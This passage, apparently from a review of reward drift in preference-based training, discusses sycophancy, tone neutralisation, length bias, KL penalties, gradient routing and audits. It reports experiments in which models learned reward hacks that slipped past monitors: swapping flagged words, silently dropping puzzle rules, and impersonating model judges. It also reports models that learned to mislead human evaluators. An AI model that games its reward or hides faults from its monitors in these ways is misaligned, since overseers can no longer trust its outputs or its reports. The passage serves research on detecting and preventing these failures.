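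A user comparing two replies can tell which is more pleasant to read, but not what months of flattery would do to their decisions. In its first statement, quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback". A fixed reference wouldn't have solved this, because users were comparing the update with the old model and liked the change in tone they saw.

### Summaries that lost their emotion

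Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026), in *Why Summaries Turn Neutral*, measured drift in the tone of summaries. They trained Llama and Mistral models to summarise Reddit posts and news articles that had a clear positive or negative tone. They trained some models by reinforcement learning with a reward model and others by direct preference optimisation (DPO). Both methods start from preferences, so this case involves comparative feedback.

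A separate classifier scored the sentiment of each summary. If every summary sounds neutral, these scores have a low variance. The researchers also measured ROUGE-L, which is the overlap between a summary and a model answer. Training used different strengths of a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

| Training | Penalty strength | Sentiment variance | Change in variance | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
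| Starting model | | 0.210 | | 35.8 |
| DPO | 0.1 | 0.168 | −20% | 36.1 |
| DPO | 0.2 | 0.152 | −28% | 36.4 |
| DPO | 0.5 | 0.141 | −33% | 36.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.05 | 0.184 | −12% | 36.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.1 | 0.121 | −42% | 36.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.2 | 0.073 | −65% | 37.1 |

The summaries became more neutral in every run, while the usual measure of quality improved slightly. Three people who read 50 pairs of summaries also noticed the difference. After reinforcement learning, the sentiment of the summaries also matched the source texts less closely, so a reader would get a less accurate idea of how an angry post sounded. A neutral summary isn't always worse, though, and a news editor might prefer one.

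Krasitskii and colleagues suggest that neutral wording is a safe choice when different people's preferences conflict. But their experiment didn't include a model trained on scores, so it can't show whether scores would have preserved more of the emotion.

### Winning by length

Companies are tempted to train their models to win head-to-head votes because a higher place on a public leaderboard is good advertising. Wen and colleagues point out that companies use Chatbot Arena's ratings to evaluate, train and promote their models, although the voters are often untrained and may spend only about a minute on each vote. A voter in a hurry can see at once which answer is longer and better formatted, but needs more time to check the facts.

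Umer and colleagues' results on AlpacaEval 2.0 show how much answer length can affect win rates. In this test, GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with a fixed set of reference answers. Two trained models had almost the same raw win rate, about 48%, but one model's answers were 61% longer on average. After a correction for length, that model's win rate was 37.7% and the other's was 56.5%.

The judge in this test was a model, so the test doesn't show how much length would sway the public. The result is consistent with Tripathi and colleagues' finding that a more assertive tone moved weak models up a leaderboard based on comparisons. But length is also a problem for absolute judgements. Wen and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which a reward model learned from upvotes on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, and the policy trained with that model wrote longer but worse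 answers.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that such failures have a common cause. Human feedback, AI feedback and automatic tests all simplify what people want, and training exploits whatever the simplification leaves out. If they are right, replacing comparisons with scores won't prevent drift, and developers will have to limit how far training can exploit the evaluator or help the evaluator notice more.

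### Penalising distance from the starting model

The most common safeguard is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Instead of maximising the average reward alone, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(y)\big] - \beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

for each prompt, where $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy $\pi$ and the starting model $\pi_0$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The policy that maximises this expression gives each answer a probability proportional to

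$$\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Suppose a chatbot initially answers questions about warfarin with a firm warning 90% of the time and a smoother but weaker one 10% of the time. The reward model rates the smoother answer 1 point higher. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy gives the smoother answer 23% of the time. With $\beta = 0.5$ this rises to 45%, and with $\beta = 0.1$ to more than 99.9%.

The formula also implies that if two answers have the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities stays as it was in the starting model. If training reaches the optimum, the penalty therefore prevents random drift that the reward doesn't encourage, but it only limits drift that raises the reward. It limits real improvements in the same way, because the calculation would be identical if the smoother answer were also the safer one.

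A penalty also makes training less sensitive to small errors in the reward. Without one, as in the cycle of three answers, a tiny change in the rewards can make the policy switch completely to another answer. With $\beta = 1$, a reward lead of 0.01 changes the ratio of the two answers' probabilities by only 1%. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) proves a similar result in general for a related method, which rewards the policy for keeping its choices varied. The policy then changes smoothly with the reward, but gives up some reward.

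A weak penalty may not be enough to prevent drift. Umer and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.01, and results from standard training with a Bradley–Terry reward model still peaked and then got worse.

Krasitskii and colleagues blame the penalty for making summaries neutral. This is surprising, because a stronger penalty should keep the summaries closer to those of the starting model, which had the highest variance. In their experiment, a stronger penalty lowered the variance.

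Part of their argument rests on a misleading figure. They traced how each part of the training objective affected emotional words and reported that the penalty accounts for about 82% of the suppression. But their results show that 82% of the penalty's own effect was negative. The corresponding figures were 58% for the reward model and 75% for a third component, which limits the size of each update. These percentages don't show which component had the largest effect overall.

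The penalty in their setup does seem to have encouraged neutral wording, and their attempted remedy is better evidence of this. Relaxing the penalty on emotional words by 30% raised the variance from 0.121 to 0.158, and relaxing it by 50% raised it to 0.167. This restored roughly 40% to 50% of the variance that training had removed, while ROUGE-L fell by at most half a point.

The penalty may have had the opposite effect to the one the formula predicts because one of its two parts had too much influence during training. The first part favours words to which the starting model gave a high probability, and the second favours variety. Together they pull the policy back to the starting model, but if the first part were too strong, the policy would learn to prefer the most common and least emotional words. The study doesn't settle whether this happened, so the explanation still needs to be tested.

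### Watching for lopsided gains

Umer and colleagues designed a controller to detect when a policy is improving mainly in one respect. Their preference model compares answers on three dimensions, which roughly correspond to helpfulness versus verbosity, accuracy versus fluency, and safety versus directness. The policy writes eight answers to each prompt, and the preference model compares each answer with the others on every dimension.

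The controller then works as follows:

1. It measures how much the answers' results vary on each dimension, as a share of the total variation.
2. It compares these shares with the shares at the start of training, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence.
3. If the difference is above a threshold, it gives less weight to any dimension whose share has grown and more to the others. It also strengthens the penalty for distance from the starting model.
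4. Once the shares have recovered, it gradually returns the weights and the penalty to their original values.

If three dimensions each start with a third of the variation, and the first dimension's share grows to 60% while the others fall to 20% each, the divergence is 0.15. At the strongest setting, one correction multiplies the first dimension's weight by 0.43 and the other two by 1.29, so the policy can gain less from the first dimension.

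The controller made little difference after one pass through the training prompts. After three passes, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval was 3.67 points higher with the controller than without it, and after five it was 8.65 points higher. Performance stayed within about half a point of its peak with the controller but declined without it.

Setting the threshold very low produced worse results than switching the controller off. Some concentration is legitimate, since answers to factual questions should differ most in accuracy. A controller that reacts too early removes real improvements.

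More fundamentally, the controller can monitor only the dimensions that the preference model represents. In the website example, where an agent moved hours from security to appearance, a preference model with no dimension for security would show no sign of the loss. Umer and colleagues note this limit. They tested the method with only one starting model and one preference dataset, and their main measures came from automated judges.

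### When penalties teach a policy to hide its faults

Penalising a known fault can teach a model to commit it in a form that evaluators don't detect. In one of the simplest tests in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a small model answered questions such as what colour a banana is. It earned a bonus for adding an unnecessary word such as "actually" or "indeed". An automatic monitor could detect "actually" but not "indeed". When the researchers penalised the answers it flagged, the model learned to write "indeed" instead.

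The same pattern appeared in an eight-billion-parameter model solving arithmetic puzzles in code. The model had to combine given numbers to reach a target, using each number once, and submit a test along with its solution. It earned a reward if the solution passed that test. It could cheat by submitting a test that always passes, removing the rule that each number be used once, or changing the problem to an easier one. The monitor detected only tests that always pass.

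Penalising these stopped the model from using them, but it learned to remove the rule about the numbers instead, and did so in about 26% of attempts. The monitor flagged nothing, so a developer relying on it could easily have concluded that the model had stopped cheating.

The rewards in these experiments came from programs, not comparisons. But an evaluator who always votes against one kind of fault and never notices another creates a similar incentive, because outputs with the unnoticed fault can still win.

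Ward and colleagues instead use gradient routing. They add two small sets of new parameters to a model and leave the original ones unchanged. Training updates both sets unless the monitor flags an attempt, in which case it updates only the second. After training, the developer deletes the second set. The monitor never changes the reward, so the policy gains no reward by avoiding detection.

Before the deletion, the puzzle-solving model submitted meaningless tests in up to 38% of attempts. Afterwards it hardly ever cheated, even in ways the monitor couldn't detect. It also solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than the starting model on a version of the task that allowed no cheating. The routing contributed to the drop in cheating, since the model still cheated about 22% of the time when the researchers let every attempt update both sets and then deleted one.

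The policy was already earning full rewards from the detectable cheat, which is probably why the undetectable ones didn't appear. In some of the other tests, the policy used undetectable cheats throughout training, and the deletion still removed most of them. The researchers are less sure why, but both kinds of cheating may depend on the same parameters.

The method can fail if the detected and undetected faults have little in common. It can also delete useful skills that ended up in the second set, and in several tests it led to lower performance than a simple penalty did. The researchers deliberately chose tasks in which penalties lead to hidden cheating, so 26% isn't an estimate of how often this happens elsewhere. The monitors were simple rules with known blind spots, and nobody has shown that the method works as well when a language model does the monitoring.

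Using gradient routing with comparisons would also require someone to flag individual outputs. Like choosing an outside option, this is a small absolute judgement.

### Helping evaluators see more

Another approach is to give evaluators better information. For example, an AI system could criticise each answer, write tests for a program, or break a long task into parts that a person can check. Someone comparing two websites could receive a security report on each. Security would then affect the comparison, so the agent would gain less by neglecting it.

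In Chandna and colleagues' replication, accuracy rose well above chance only when the whole story was available, which gives some idea of how much a better-informed evaluator might help. But the policy and the reward model both gained access to the story, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better informing the evaluator.

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* also describes a simple program to help evaluators, which compared every quotation in the policy's argument with the story and marked whether the words appeared there. An evaluator with this aid can spot an invented quotation immediately, but can still miss a real quotation that doesn't support the conclusion.

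Evaluators may not judge better just by putting in more effort. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, the students spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests when judging the trained model's programs than when judging the starting model's, but they made more mistakes. Their tests were usually simple, and the trained model had become good at passing simple tests. An AI assistant that wrote harder tests might have caught more errors.

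Training can also exploit an AI assistant's blind spots. Ward and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which policies learned cheats that were too subtle for a model judge to catch, or tricked the judge by impersonating it. Wen and colleagues note that few studies of AI assistance have tested it on misleading errors, the kind evaluators most need help with. A study that uses only ordinary mistakes could overstate how useful an assistant would be after a policy had trained against it.

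### Audits kept out of training

Developers can also measure a property regularly without using the results in training. Ward and colleagues did this with a separate test that the puzzle-solving model never saw. The monitor reported no cheating, but the test revealed the 26%.

A small audit is enough to find a common fault. If a fault occurs in about 26% of attempts, an auditor who always recognises it has a 95% chance of finding it in ten randomly chosen attempts. If it occurs in 1% of attempts, the auditor needs 299 attempts for the same chance. Finding rare but serious faults therefore requires either large audits or prompts designed to provoke them.

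An audit also has to measure the right property. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy before the GPT-4o update but had no test for it in its release process. It has since said it will add one, give more weight to the impressions of expert testers, and block a release over problems such as deception or hallucination even when user tests look good. The expert testers' vague sense that something was off proved more useful than the measurements, which is a good reason to include some auditors who aren't working from a list.

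Wen and colleagues tested whether a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, could detect flawed programs. In earlier research, a probe had done this almost perfectly for a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs. Wen and colleagues' own model had learned to mislead people without anyone intending it, and on its programs the best probe did little better than guessing. Audit methods should therefore be tested on faults that arose during ordinary training.

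Even a good audit loses some of its value when developers use it to choose between models. Suppose ten versions are equally good, and an audit measures each with a random error that has a standard deviation of 2 points. The version with the best result will look about 3 points better than it is. If the developer keeps training new versions and choosing the winner, the audit slowly becomes another training signal. Reserving a second audit for the chosen version avoids this, provided that the developer doesn't respond to a bad result by trying again until a version passes.
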